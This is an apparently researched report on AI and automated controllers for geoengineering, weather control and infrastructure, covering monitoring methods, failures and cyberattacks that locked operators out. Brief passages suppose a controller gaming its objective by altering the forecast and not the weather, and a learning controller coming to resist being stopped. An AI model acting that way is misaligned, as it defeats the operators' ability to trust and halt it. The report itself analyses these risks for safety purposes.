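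*A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which regional fluctuations exceed the effect of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) for years to decades. People could then believe that the system had failed when it was working as designed. They could just as easily credit the controller with a run of good harvests it didn't cause. If a drought struck in the third year of a programme, neither the affected government nor the people running the controller could quickly find out whether the programme had caused it.

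This limits what a controller can sensibly regulate. T0, T1 and T2 are averages over large parts of the globe, so they contain relatively little chance variation. If a controller tried to hold each country's rainfall at a target, many of its adjustments would be responses to chance variation in the weather.

### Reinforcement learning for aerosol injection

In *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2019), the Oxford researchers Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold proposed much finer control. They pointed to simulations in which crude SAI did serious harm in regions such as India and West Africa, and argued that existing studies considered too few injection patterns to find better ones. In their design, a program chooses once a year how much aerosol to put into each of 73 latitude bands. With ten possible amounts per band, it has 10⁷³ options each year, far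 too many to try one by one.

The program would learn from a reward. For every cell on a map of the Earth, the researchers add up how far rainfall and temperature have moved from their pre-industrial averages, and the reward is minus the largest total. This is meant to stop the program from getting a good global average through actions that are disastrous for one place. But the map has 7,008 cells, and in any single year the worst cell will often be the worst because of chance weather, so the reward would contain a lot of the noise described above. The reward also doesn't increase when any cell except the worst one improves.

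HadCM3, the climate model Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold chose, is fast for its field, but simulating one year takes about 15 hours on a single processor thread, so a ten-year training episode would take about six days. They therefore planned to replace it during training with a neural network, trained on 2,000 samples of HadCM3's output, that could predict the next year in milliseconds. They would then check the finished injection policies in HadCM3 or other climate models. That check would be essential, because a program searching 10⁷³ options is likely to find some for which the network's predictions are wrong. They also assumed that all aerosol disappears within a year, which removes one of the delays a real controller would face.

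The paper describes early work on the substitute model and reports no trained controller. Five years later, Cavraro still listed reinforcement learning only as a technique that researchers could apply to the injection equipment. The proposal is best read as a research plan. The SAI controllers that have produced results use written formulas.

### Stardust's requirements

The most detailed specification for a controllable SAI system comes from Stardust, an Israel-based company that develops particles and equipment for SAI and wants to build such a system. Waxman and colleagues, who work for Stardust, published the specification in April 2026. They say that governments should set the requirements, and they offer theirs as a first proposal that also guides the company's research.

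Their central decision is to set the strictest requirements on the forcing that the particles produce, and not on the climate that results. Forcing follows fairly directly from the amount, position and optical properties of the particles. The effect on regional climate depends on processes that models represent poorly, and Waxman and colleagues expect large uncertainties to remain for the foreseeable future. The main requirements for control are:

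| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Adjustment | Significant changes to the forcing within a month |
| Position | Separate control in latitude bands 20 degrees wide |
| Local accuracy | Forcing predictable to better than 10 per cent, averaged over a month and 1,000 km |
| Balance between hemispheres | Forcing in each hemisphere predictable and controllable to better than 0.2 W/m² |
| Fast shutdown | After injections stop, forcing falls by about 63 per cent in a year and is negligible after about five |
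| Gradual shutdown | Controlled reduction over several years to a decade |

They chose a month because the atmosphere's fastest responses to a change in forcing take weeks, and 1,000 kilometres because stratospheric winds mix the particles over about that distance in the same time. They limit the imbalance between the hemispheres because they estimate that an imbalance of 0.2 W/m² would move the tropical rain belt by about 0.2 degrees of latitude and change an index of monsoon rainfall by about 0.7 per cent, if existing model results hold. Shutdown is gradual to avoid termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if a large programme stopped suddenly.

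Operators would start with a pilot phase in which the global forcing stayed far below 0.3 W/m². They would measure the particles and infer the forcing from them to within about 10 per cent. At around 0.3 W/m², they would have to use satellites to detect the change in the Earth's energy balance directly. Until then, no one would know whether the injections produced the forcing that the operators had predicted.

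Two of the requirements conflict. If the particles decay over a year, stopping every injection lowers the forcing by only 8 per cent in the first month. Operators with spare aircraft could add cooling within a month, but they couldn't remove much in that time. If a controller injected too much because of a false reading, it would have to wait for the particles to decay, and so would anyone who overrode it. Particles that fell out faster would shorten the wait, but the planet would then warm faster if injections stopped by accident.

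Some limits would also be hard to check. Waxman and colleagues would allow SAI to change the ozone layer by no more than 1 Dobson unit, averaged over most of the globe, which they acknowledge is slightly below the smallest trend current instruments can measure. They don't specify how to verify compliance, how much confidence to require or which forcing pattern to use. These omissions are reasonable for a first proposal from engineers, but they leave open whether a system that met every requirement would be safe.

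Stardust has a commercial interest in the answers. Its requirements limit stratospheric heating and chemical reactions on the particles. Sulphate, the material used in most earlier studies, has known weaknesses in both areas, so the requirements favour the purpose-made particles the company hopes to sell. The limits may still be right, since independent researchers have raised the same problems, but a company shouldn't be the only one to set the requirements for its own product.

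David Keith and Daniele Visioni, two prominent SAI researchers, support research on SAI but object to the for-profit business model. In *Why the for-profit race into solar geoengineering is bad for science and public trust* (2025), they responded to the news that Stardust had raised 60 million dollars. They disputed some of the technical claims that companies in the field had made and argued that publicly coordinated, openly funded research should lead the development of the technology.

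### Using chaos to control the weather

The atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that small differences grow into large ones. A small push at the right place and time might therefore be enough to weaken a storm. But finding the right place requires a forecast, and chaos limits how accurate forecasts can be.

Many earlier studies avoided this difficulty by simulating a storm, changing something, simulating it again and comparing the two runs. Such a "perfect model" experiment treats the first simulation as the truth, as if the storm's future could be known exactly. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) argues that experiments of this kind cannot robustly find small perturbations that exploit chaos. A tiny push that works in one simulation may have a different effect if the starting conditions differ by less than any instrument could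 detect.

Miyoshi and Sun (2022) offered a stricter test in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*. In a control simulation experiment, one simulation plays the role of nature. The controller gets only imperfect measurements of that simulation, makes its own forecasts and adds its pushes to the simulated nature. Its incomplete information therefore limits how well it performs, as it would with real weather.

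They first tried this on three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection. The solution traces a shape like a butterfly, circling one wing for a while and then switching to the other at times that are hard to predict. The controller had to keep the solution on one wing. It ran a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, picked the best and the worst, and used the difference between them to set its push. When the forecasts extended far enough ahead, it succeeded with pushes smaller than 3 per cent of the measurement error.

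The three-equation Lorenz model is far simpler than a storm. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (Sawada, 2024) used a larger Lorenz model, with 40 variables arranged in a ring like points around a circle of latitude. The controller could measure only half of the variables. It acted only when its average forecast, about a day ahead in real terms, exceeded 12 somewhere in the ring, which happens about once in a thousand cases. It reduced the extremes with small, local, intermittent pushes. Sawada also had it discard the smallest pushes, because no real equipment could deliver them accurately.

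Sawada justifies the trigger by assuming that society would agree to intervene when most forecasts show an extreme event within a day. This is like the closing level of the Maeslant barrier, where people set the rule in advance and software applies it. However, the Dutch authorities know how closing the barrier affects the water on each side, whereas with weather control it would be much less certain who would be hit by the storm instead.

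### A simulated typhoon

Sawada's method, ensemble Kalman control, reuses weather services' software for correcting forecasts. That software normally compares a forecast with a measurement and adjusts its estimate of the atmosphere accordingly. Ensemble Kalman control instead enters the desired future as a measurement. The software then calculates how the present would have to differ for that future to occur, and that difference is the push to apply.

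For one variable the calculation is short:

push = covariance / (variance + tolerance) × (target − forecast)

Suppose a hundred forecasts of a typhoon differ slightly, and those with drier air at one spot now tend to have higher central pressure an hour later, meaning a weaker storm. The covariance between humidity and later pressure is −0.2, the variance of the pressure is 4 and the tolerance is 1. To raise the pressure by 5 hectopascals (hPa), the software calculates a humidity change of −0.2 / (4 + 1) × 5 = −0.2, a reduction of 0.2 grams of water vapour per kilogram of air at that spot. A larger tolerance makes the change smaller and the result less exact.

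Sawada and colleagues applied this to an idealised typhoon in a regional weather model with a grid spacing of five kilometres. The controller used 100 one-hour forecasts and could intervene every hour for 72 hours. Its target was a central pressure of 960 hPa in the model's lowest layer, up from about 955 hPa at the start. It could only remove water vapour, and only from that layer within 500 kilometres of the centre. The researchers repeated the experiment with six settings that restricted the controller to progressively fewer places.

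Five of the six settings weakened the typhoon and substantially reduced its strongest winds. The controller chose spots about 250 kilometres from the centre, where drier air reduced the formation of tall clouds around the eye and the heat those clouds release. Tighter restrictions delayed the weakening but led to a similar result, except for the sixth and tightest setting, which failed. A single typhoon can't show how often the method works, and Sawada and colleagues leave that question to later research.

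The experiment made the controller's task easier in other ways too. The same weather model produced both the typhoon and the forecasts, so the controller's physics was exactly right. The controller also received better measurements than anyone can get from inside a real typhoon. They covered wind, temperature and humidity at every second grid point, every hour, with errors of 0.1 metres per second for wind and 0.1 degrees for temperature.

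Each push could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with the 100,000 that an earlier study of cooling the sea surface had called for, but the amount of water involved was large. The controller typically removed half a gram of water vapour from each kilogram of air in a layer about 500 metres deep, or roughly 300,000 tonnes of water over 1,000 square kilometres. Sawada and colleagues equate this with cutting evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50 per cent. They mention thin chemical films on the water, which have cut evaporation by up to half under ideal conditions. But a film would have to survive typhoon waves, and crews would have to move it every hour.

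### Simulated rain

Research on controlling rainfall has started with smaller cases. In *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control*, Ohtsuka, Okazaki and colleagues (2024) simulated a single rain cloud in a vertical slice of air 20 kilometres wide. They ran 3,880 trials, changing the starting conditions at one grid point each time, to learn how each change affected the rain on the ground. An optimisation program then found the smallest combination of changes that would cut the rain everywhere by 10 per cent. When they ran the weather model again with those changes, the rain came close to that target. The result was less accurate for a 20 per cent cut, because the method assumes that doubling a change doubles its effect. The trial runs alone took four hours, so a real cloud of this kind would have stopped raining before the plan was ready.

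*Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (Higuchi, Nagai and colleagues, 2025) moved from one cloud to a simulation of Japan and its surroundings, based on the real weather of 15 July 2007, and its results were less encouraging. Four search methods chose where and how to alter the wind to reduce six hours of rain over a target area. Changing one grid cell, 20 kilometres on each side, had a negligible effect, so the team had to change 25 neighbouring cells at once, in the five lowest layers, an area of about 10,000 square kilometres. No known machine could change the wind over such an area, which Higuchi and colleagues call a major challenge. Some of the stronger changes also crashed the weather model because they broke its physical consistency. Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of the best place to try next, reduced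 the rain most reliably.

A learned weather model makes the search much faster. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) used GenCast, which generates a forecast by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. They nudged each step towards less rain in a chosen area, and took the difference between the nudged and original forecasts as the intervention. Finding an intervention for one event took 8.4 seconds. Across 219 extreme rainfall events from 2022, forecast rain in the target areas fell by 31 to 85 per cent, depending on the strength of the nudge.

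Those figures describe forecasts, and a forecast is easier to change than the weather. Ueyama and colleagues compared their method with one designed to make weather models produce wrong forecasts by slightly altering their input. This second method did even better by the same measure, removing 95 per cent of the forecast rain. In some cases the rain vanished from the forecast without appearing anywhere else, and the largest changes were high in the atmosphere, where they have little to do with heavy rain. An automatic controller set only to minimise forecast rain would select this useless solution.

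Ueyama and colleagues give three reasons to think their own interventions are more realistic: the changes are concentrated at the heights where heavy rain forms, GenCast's internal calculations stay closer to those for real weather, and some of the effect carries over to a second learned model, GraphCast. In an example from Japan, only part of the decrease in rain appeared in GraphCast. The two models were also trained on similar records of past weather, so they may have the same errors. Ueyama and colleagues describe checking the interventions in a physics-based weather model as a more rigorous test, but nobody has done this yet.

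In the more realistic forecasts, less rain in the target area often meant more rain next door. The program's instructions covered only the average rain inside the target, so they did not penalise extra rain elsewhere. Someone would have to decide how much weight to give a flood in the neighbouring district, and the program would apply that decision within seconds.

The typhoon and rainfall studies also disagree about what people could physically change. Sawada and colleagues remove water vapour over the sea. Ueyama and colleagues rule that out because the ocean replaces the moisture too quickly. They alter temperature and wind instead, but don't name a device that could do it. For now, the lack of equipment to make such changes is a bigger obstacle than the control software, and faster optimisation doesn't help much without that equipment.

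Japan's Moonshot programme, which aims to find ways of reducing heavy rain by 2050, funded most of this research, including the typhoon study and both of the larger rainfall studies. The conclusions of these three studies are cautious, and Ohtsuka and colleagues state that no study has succeeded in controlling severe weather in the real world.

### Cloud seeding

Cloud seeding is the only form of weather modification in regular use. Some clouds contain water droplets that stay liquid below freezing. Aircraft or ground stations release silver iodide, whose crystals resemble ice, so the droplets freeze onto them and grow until they fall as snow or rain. The method needs a suitable cloud, so it can't end a drought under a clear sky. It also has no proven ability to weaken a storm.

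The studies reviewed in *Cloud Seeding Technology* (US Government Accountability Office, 2024) estimated that seeding increased precipitation by between 0 and 20 per cent. The clearest evidence comes from Idaho in January 2017, when radar showed bands of snow that followed the path of the seeding aircraft. Researchers could recognise the effect because little or no snow was falling naturally. In most storms, seeded and natural snow fall together and no instrument can tell them apart.

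AI mainly helps choose when and where to seed clouds. Learned models can search satellite and radar images for suitable clouds and forecast their movement over the next few hours, and drones can deliver the silver iodide without risking a crew. This may reduce wasted flights, but it doesn't change how much snow a seeded cloud can produce. A model that picks clouds for an operator is at the forecasting or advisory end of the scale of delegation.

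The United States once tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them. Sawada and colleagues recount that an aircraft dropped eight canisters of silver iodide into Hurricane Esther in September 1961, and a second aircraft then measured less energy in the winds near the eye. Project Stormfury continued the work for about two decades without confirming a robust effect. Researchers later saw unseeded hurricanes go through the same changes, so the weakening after seeding could have happened anyway.

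People can also blame seeding for weather it didn't cause. On 2 July 2025 the company Rainmaker seeded clouds in south-central Texas. Two days later, floods in the Texas Hill Country killed more than 100 people, and many people on social media accused the company of causing them. Meteorologists rejected the accusation, since the storms drew on a huge supply of tropical moisture and a small seeding flight could not have produced that much rain. The same accusation would be much harder to dismiss if it were made against a controller strong enough to move a storm.

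Researchers usually settle such questions with randomised trials, in which they seed some suitable clouds, chosen at random, and leave the rest alone. A winter has many such clouds, but only a few typhoons reach Japan each year, and a trial would require the operators to leave some of them alone on purpose.

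## How are autonomous controllers monitored, and what does monitoring miss?

People who run a dam or a cooling plant may have only hours or minutes to notice a fault, so they can't wait for years of statistics to learn whether the controller is working. They need to watch the sensors, the model's forecasts and their uncertainty, the controller's commands, the equipment's response, and the monitoring system itself.

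In the hypothetical reservoir, monitoring only the water level can miss a fault. Suppose driftwood slowly blocks the gate. A controller whose correction grows for as long as an error lasts will keep the level at 100 metres by opening the gate a little further each week. The only sign of the blockage is that the gate keeps opening while the release stays at 40 cubic metres a second. If nobody compares the gate's position with the release, the operators won't discover the problem until a storm arrives and the gate can't open any further.

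### Checking the readings

Software can test each reading before the controller uses it. A level of 250 metres is impossible at this reservoir, and so is a jump of two metres in a minute. Small waves keep a working gauge's reading moving by a few millimetres, so a gauge that shows exactly 100.00 for an hour has probably stuck. But these tests miss any false reading that looks ordinary, such as one from a gauge whose post has sunk by five centimetres.

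A physical model can catch some of the remaining faults. With 60 cubic metres a second flowing in and 40 flowing out, the level has to rise, so if the gauge stays still, at least one of the three measurements is wrong. This only works if somebody measures the inflow. If the software calculates the inflow from the level, a stuck gauge makes it calculate an inflow of 40, equal to the release, and all the numbers agree. A second gauge of a different type, with its own cable, would expose the fault.

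Another way to test a learned model is to check its predictions against physics. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes checks that certain quantities always rise and fall together. For example, a model of a cooling plant should never predict that more heat from the computers will reduce the power needed for cooling. If it does, it has learned a coincidence in its training data.

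All these checks compare readings with each other or with physical laws, so they detect corrupted data only when it is inconsistent with one or the other. They miss readings that are false but consistent, which can come from a shared fault or from an attacker trying to hide the system's real state from operators. Sensors that share a power supply, a network or a maintenance contractor are more likely to be wrong at the same time.

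### Trials without authority, and logs

Before engineers let a controller operate the gate, they can feed it live readings and record what it would have done. CISA and its partners recommend several stages of testing before that point, first on dedicated test equipment and then on more realistic systems that include real control hardware.

A trial in which the controller's commands aren't carried out exposes gross errors safely, but it can't show how the process would respond to them. Suppose the controller would have raised a reservoir's release at noon, but the operators left the gate where it was. By evening the water is higher than it would have been under the controller, so the controller's next command is different from the one it would have given. Engineers can judge individual commands from such a trial, but they need a simulator or a cautious live test to judge a whole day of them.

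Logs let engineers reconstruct a decision afterwards. The agencies recommend recording an AI system's inputs and outputs, with the time, under a separate identity from human users, so that investigators can tell who or what moved a gate. To repeat the calculation, engineers also need the exact version of the model and any random numbers it used. If they retrain a controller every day, they have to keep every day's version.

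### How quickly can a detector find drift?

Drift rarely produces a single large error. Suppose the errors in the reservoir's hourly inflow forecasts average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 cubic metres a second. Then builders pave part of the valley, rain runs off faster, and the inflow averages 5 cubic metres a second more than forecast. A single error of that size doesn't stand out, because the old forecasts were already wrong by at least that much in about one hour in three.

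A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small errors until they become conspicuous. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954. The software divides each error (actual minus forecast) by the usual standard deviation, then updates a running sum:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + standardised error − 0.5)

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) monitor measures each hour's forecast error in standard deviations, subtracts an allowance of 0.5, and adds the result to a running sum that cannot fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the sum passes 5. While the forecasts are sound, the allowance keeps the sum near zero, and false alarms occur about once every 930 hours. If the average error rises by one standard deviation, the sum grows by 0.5 an hour on average and passes 5 after about 10 hours.

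A simple alarm that triggers on any single error above three standard deviations gives false alarms more often, about once every 740 hours, and takes longer to detect the same shift, 44 hours on average.

Engineers can move the threshold, but a longer time between false alarms always costs some delay. The figures below are for hourly forecasts.

| Threshold | Average delay in finding a shift of one standard deviation | Average time between false alarms |
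|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 hours | 5 days |
| 4 | 8 hours | 14 days |
| 5 | 10 hours | 39 days |
| 8 | 16 hours | 2 years |

The right threshold depends on how often the model drifts. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of true ones. If the model drifts twice a year, a threshold of 5 adds about nine false alarms a year, so more than four in five alarms are false, and people soon stop responding to them. Raising the threshold to 8 nearly eliminates the false alarms but delays detection by another six hours, a worthwhile tradeoff at a reservoir in dry weather.

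No threshold in the table would raise an alarm soon enough in the storm that fills the dam in less than three hours. Sampling every five minutes would cut the ten-sample delay to 50 minutes, but it would cause a false alarm about every three days. False alarms would probably be even more frequent than that, because the calculation assumes that each error is independent of the last, and a river forecast that misses the start of a flood is usually still too low five minutes later.

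The sum also detects only forecasts that are too low. Engineers need a second sum for forecasts that are too high, which doubles the false alarms. Even when an alarm is correct, operators can't tell from it whether the river, the model or the gauge has changed.

### Google's cooling controller

Google's data-centre cooling system is one of the best-documented learned controllers in real use. When it started in 2016, it only recommended actions, which operators carried out by hand. They found this too much work and asked whether they could get the same savings without it. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling directly.

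Every five minutes the system sends readings from thousands of sensors to Google's cloud, where neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discards actions whose predicted results are too uncertain, checks the rest against limits the operators set, and picks the one predicted to use the least energy. The data centre's own control system then checks the command against a second set of limits before carrying it out, so a mistake made in the cloud can reach the pumps only if it also passes this local check.

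If the AI breaks a safety limit, Google's cooling system automatically switches to a neutral state, gradually, to prevent sudden changes. Operators can leave AI control at any time and return to the older on-site rules. Google limited the controller to a narrower range of settings than was possible, giving up some savings for safety. Google reports that the improvement in cooling efficiency still grew from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent in nine months.

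Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms but give no figures on how they performed, such as how often the local check blocked a command. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed account since then. It describes tests of a similar algorithm that DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane ran at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic.

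This controller generates 100,000 possible actions at each step. The software can easily enforce limits on commands by never generating a command outside them. Enforcing limits on results, such as a maximum water temperature, requires a forecast. Several neural networks, trained from different random starting points, each predict the temperature, and the software uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose they predict 7.0 °C on average with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the limit is 7.5 °C, and engineers have asked for a margin of two standard deviations. The software rejects the action because 7.0 + 2 × 0.3 = 7.6 °C, which is above the limit.

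Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee that future readings would stay within limits, because the software keeps them there only if its prediction model is correct. Disagreement between the networks can warn that the model is wrong, but networks trained on the same records can all make the same mistake. Daily retraining helps the model follow real changes in the building, but if a thermometer drifts slowly, the model can learn the false readings as normal. Its forecast errors then stay small, and a CUSUM raises no alarm.

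In the tests, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days. This let the researchers compare them in similar weather and kept the rule-based controller in regular use, so they knew it still worked. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the learned controller hands control back to the ordinary rules when it finds no safe action.

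There is less public evidence about Google's own data centres. The survey doesn't count Google's controller as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to it. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), the best-documented result there is a 17.9 per cent cost reduction, which Lazic and colleagues achieved with model predictive control and reported in 2018. The 2026 paper also criticises Google's 2016 figure, a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy, because nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it.

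Other companies now sell AI cooling, but Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the savings they report are not always comparable. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that algorithms have developed faster than the evidence from deployment. Google's design is a sensible model for other plants, but most of the evidence on its safety comes from Google itself.

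### Open gates at IJmuiden

Operators can have every reading they need and still miss a failure. The sluice at IJmuiden, on the Dutch coast, has seven gates that drain surplus water from the North Sea Canal into the sea at low tide. They must close before the tide rises, because the canal leads to Amsterdam. The sluice uses conventional automation, without machine learning.

At 3:52 on 2 November 2023, during storm Ciarán, the control system of the sluice at IJmuiden switched to manual mode after a discharge and left all seven gates open. Rijkswaterstaat's staff were operating the sluice remotely from Schellingwoude, at the other end of the canal. An alarm at IJmuiden should have sounded but didn't, according to *Evaluatie hoogwater 2 november 2023*, the regional water board Waternet/AGV's own review.

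According to NL Times' *Tech failure very nearly caused massive flood in Amsterdam city center* (2024), Rijkswaterstaat's staff noticed at about 5:45 that the canal was some 20 centimetres too high. They also noticed the gates were in manual mode, but they didn't connect the two and blamed the storm.

The water board's staff had seen the unusual rise at 5:00. They were watching the canal for low water, which can make one of their pumping stations cut out. The only explanation they could think of was open gates at IJmuiden, and they contacted Rijkswaterstaat at 6:06. A technician closed the gates on site at 7:24. The canal had risen 32 centimetres, to 13 centimetres below the Dutch reference level. Some houseboats tilted, and at one group of homes the water came a few centimetres above the window frames.

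For the first time in 20 years, crews also closed the locks and emergency barriers that separate Amsterdam's city canals from the North Sea Canal. They finished at about 9:00, well within the six hours that the water board's plan allows but more than an hour after the gates at IJmuiden had closed. Earlier detection would have given them more time and a weaker current to work against.

A simple alarm that sounded whenever a gate was open and the sea was higher than the canal could have detected the failure without any forecast. The storm was a believable explanation for the high water, but not for the open gates. Afterwards Rijkswaterstaat installed an extra light and sound alarm for rising water, gave its operators more training and moved them back to IJmuiden, where they can see the gates. Investigators knew to the minute when the system changed mode, but heise online's *Remote control failed*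 reports that they didn't identify the exact cause. It says overdue maintenance and software changes may have triggered the failure.

Zeelenberg (2025), in *Flood Analysis of a Water System after Failure of a Spill-Lock Complex*, says the official safety assessment of 2019 treated a failure to close these gates as negligible. Using failure rates from another Dutch sluice, he estimates a 6 in 100,000 chance at each closure that six or seven gates stay open, or nearly 2 per cent a year with 300 closures a year. He estimates that three to five gates failing together is ten times less likely, because a fault in the shared control system usually stops all of them. The estimate is rough, but it shows how a small risk at each closure adds up when the equipment operates almost every day.

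### Silent alarms in Ohio

The alarm system can also fail. At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software stopped working in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. The operators received no notice of the failure and took the lack of new alarms to mean that the grid was in order. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force described these events in its 2004 report on the blackout that followed.

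Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major power lines in FirstEnergy's area touched trees and disconnected. Other companies telephoned about problems, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarms that matched what the callers described. The company's computer staff had restarted the failed servers at about 15:08 without checking with the operators that the alarms worked again. At about 15:42, the operators realised that something was wrong with their computers. Shortly after 16:00, the failures spread out of control, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

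The regional coordinator had a separate monitoring program that calculated the network's state from measurements across it. An analyst had turned off the program's automatic runs that day to correct an error, then forgot to turn them back on. FirstEnergy and the coordinator both lost important parts of their view of the grid that afternoon, for unrelated reasons.

Engineers can guard against a monitor failing unnoticed by having it send a test signal every minute to a separate device, which sounds an alarm if the signal stops. The test should cover the whole path to the operator, since a server can be running even when its alarms don't reach the operator.

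### Storms missing from the training data

A learned model can pass every routine check and still fail in the conditions where people need it most. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained several versions of FourCastNet, a learned weather model, on records from 1979 to 2015. One version used the full record, and another left out every tropical cyclone of Category 3 to 5, the strongest storms on the five-step scale. They then tested the versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

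The versions forecast global weather about equally well overall. But the one trained without strong cyclones could not extrapolate from weaker storms to Category 5 storms, and greatly underestimated their strength. A version trained without strong storms from just one ocean region kept some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

The experiment used only one model, FourCastNet, and newer ones may do better. But with any model, a good average score can hide a complete lack of skill at rare events. A CUSUM wouldn't help in time, because it needs several large errors and the storm may strike after the first few. An alarm set to sound when forecast winds exceed anything in the training data might never sound, because a model with this fault forecasts ordinary winds.

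Engineers can run the same kind of test before they deploy a controller. For a reservoir, they could leave the largest recorded floods out of the training data, then test the controller on them. If it fails, they have good reason to distrust the full version in a flood larger than any on record, and can choose in advance the rainfall or inflow at which to switch to a simpler controller. Measurements or an independent forecast must trigger the switch.

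### What an explanation can tell an operator

Explanation methods are meant to show why a model produced a particular output. Some estimate how much each input contributed, while others search for the smallest change in the inputs that would have led to a different decision. An operator might learn that a controller released more water mainly because of the inflow forecast, and that it would not have moved the gate if the forecast had been 10 cubic metres a second lower. The operator then knows to check that forecast first.

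The explanation doesn't show whether the forecast is right. If the level gauge has stuck at 100.00, an accurate explanation will be that the controller left the gate alone because the measured level was on target. The explanation also can't include information the model never received, such as the driftwood in the gate.

Some explanations don't reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's answer. Some methods produced much the same picture after the researchers replaced the network's learned values with random ones. An operator could find such a picture convincing although it had little to do with the decision.

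CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for operational technology. They recommend training staff to check AI output against other instruments and their own senses. At a dam, staff might walk down to the water and read the level off a painted scale.

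## How do operators lose control or get locked out?

Staff who can read the true water level off a painted scale still need a working way to control the equipment. They can lose that control because of an attacker, the equipment's design or the company that supplies it. In theory, a controller that learns from experience could also learn behaviour that makes it harder to stop.

### Attackers

On 23 December 2015, attackers used the software of three regional power companies in Ukraine to cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, describe the attack in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). By their account, the attackers took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out and opened circuit breakers at at least 27 substations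 from the ordinary control screens. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, describe workers watching the cursors move across their screens. The workers couldn't log back in because the attackers had changed the passwords.

The control system had not broken down. It carried out commands from users with valid names and passwords, as it did every day.

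The attackers also disabled the devices that carry commands from the control room to the substations, so operators who got their workstations back still couldn't have closed the breakers remotely. They erased data on company computers and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls, which kept customers from reporting outages. At about 6 p.m. they cut the backup power to one control centre, and its staff lost their view of the network as well. SANS and E-ISAC attribute the blackout to the loss of control and the delay in repairing it to the loss of view.

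CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, an entry in the cyber defence centre's legal reference work, records that staff had to go to the substations and restore them by hand. Power was back in most places in less than six hours, but Sobczak and Behr report that the worst-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they couldn't trust their networks.

The repair was quick because the companies had old-fashioned breakers that a person can close on site, and enough people to send. Automation had also made the companies more attractive targets. SANS and E-ISAC point out that all three companies could open breakers at many substations remotely, which gave an intruder the same ability.

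Much of the evidence comes from staff. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* draws on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations, and the US team could not independently review the technical evidence. SANS and E-ISAC had malware samples but no network traffic recordings. The accounts agree on the main events.

Ten years later, on 29 December 2025, attackers hit the Polish energy sector during a spell of snow and frost. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, at least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with the companies that run the local grids. The attackers had damaged the small computers that link each site to the control room. The farms kept running because generation didn't depend on the link.

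The grid companies could thus no longer monitor or control these sites, though no customer noticed and the national transmission operator saw no effect on system stability. CERT Polska says that the attackers also had enough access to interrupt generation, but that losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the grid at the time. The lost link would have mattered if a grid company had needed the farms to cut their output that morning, because it would have had to reach each site some other way.

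The attackers also tried to destroy data at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, but its security software blocked them. They got further at a smaller heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports the staff's account that someone had put the plant's local controllers into stop mode and set a password, which kept the operators from restarting them or changing their programs. The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down.

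This is a lockout in the strict sense, but the staff soon regained control. They reset the controllers to their factory settings, which removed the password, and reloaded the control programs from backups. They started at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, and the attackers stayed there until after ten. No customers lost heat or electricity.

The reset also erased the controllers' logs, and the manufacturer, Siemens, confirmed that they could not be recovered. Operators may have to choose between restoring a plant quickly and finding out what happened to it. Contractors were working on the site that day, so the company at first blamed one of their engineers, much as the staff at IJmuiden had blamed the storm. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it already knew of the other attacks. Its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) says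 the investigation took more than three months.

Operators can lose control without being locked out if they don't notice an intruder's changes. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway. Reuters' *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (2025) reports that it released 500 litres a second for four hours, or about 7,200 cubic metres in all. The owner could have closed the valve at any time but didn't know it was open. Hackread's *Norwegian Dam Valve Forced Open for Hours in Cyberattack* adds that the river bed could carry 20,000 litres a second, so the extra water endangered nobody.

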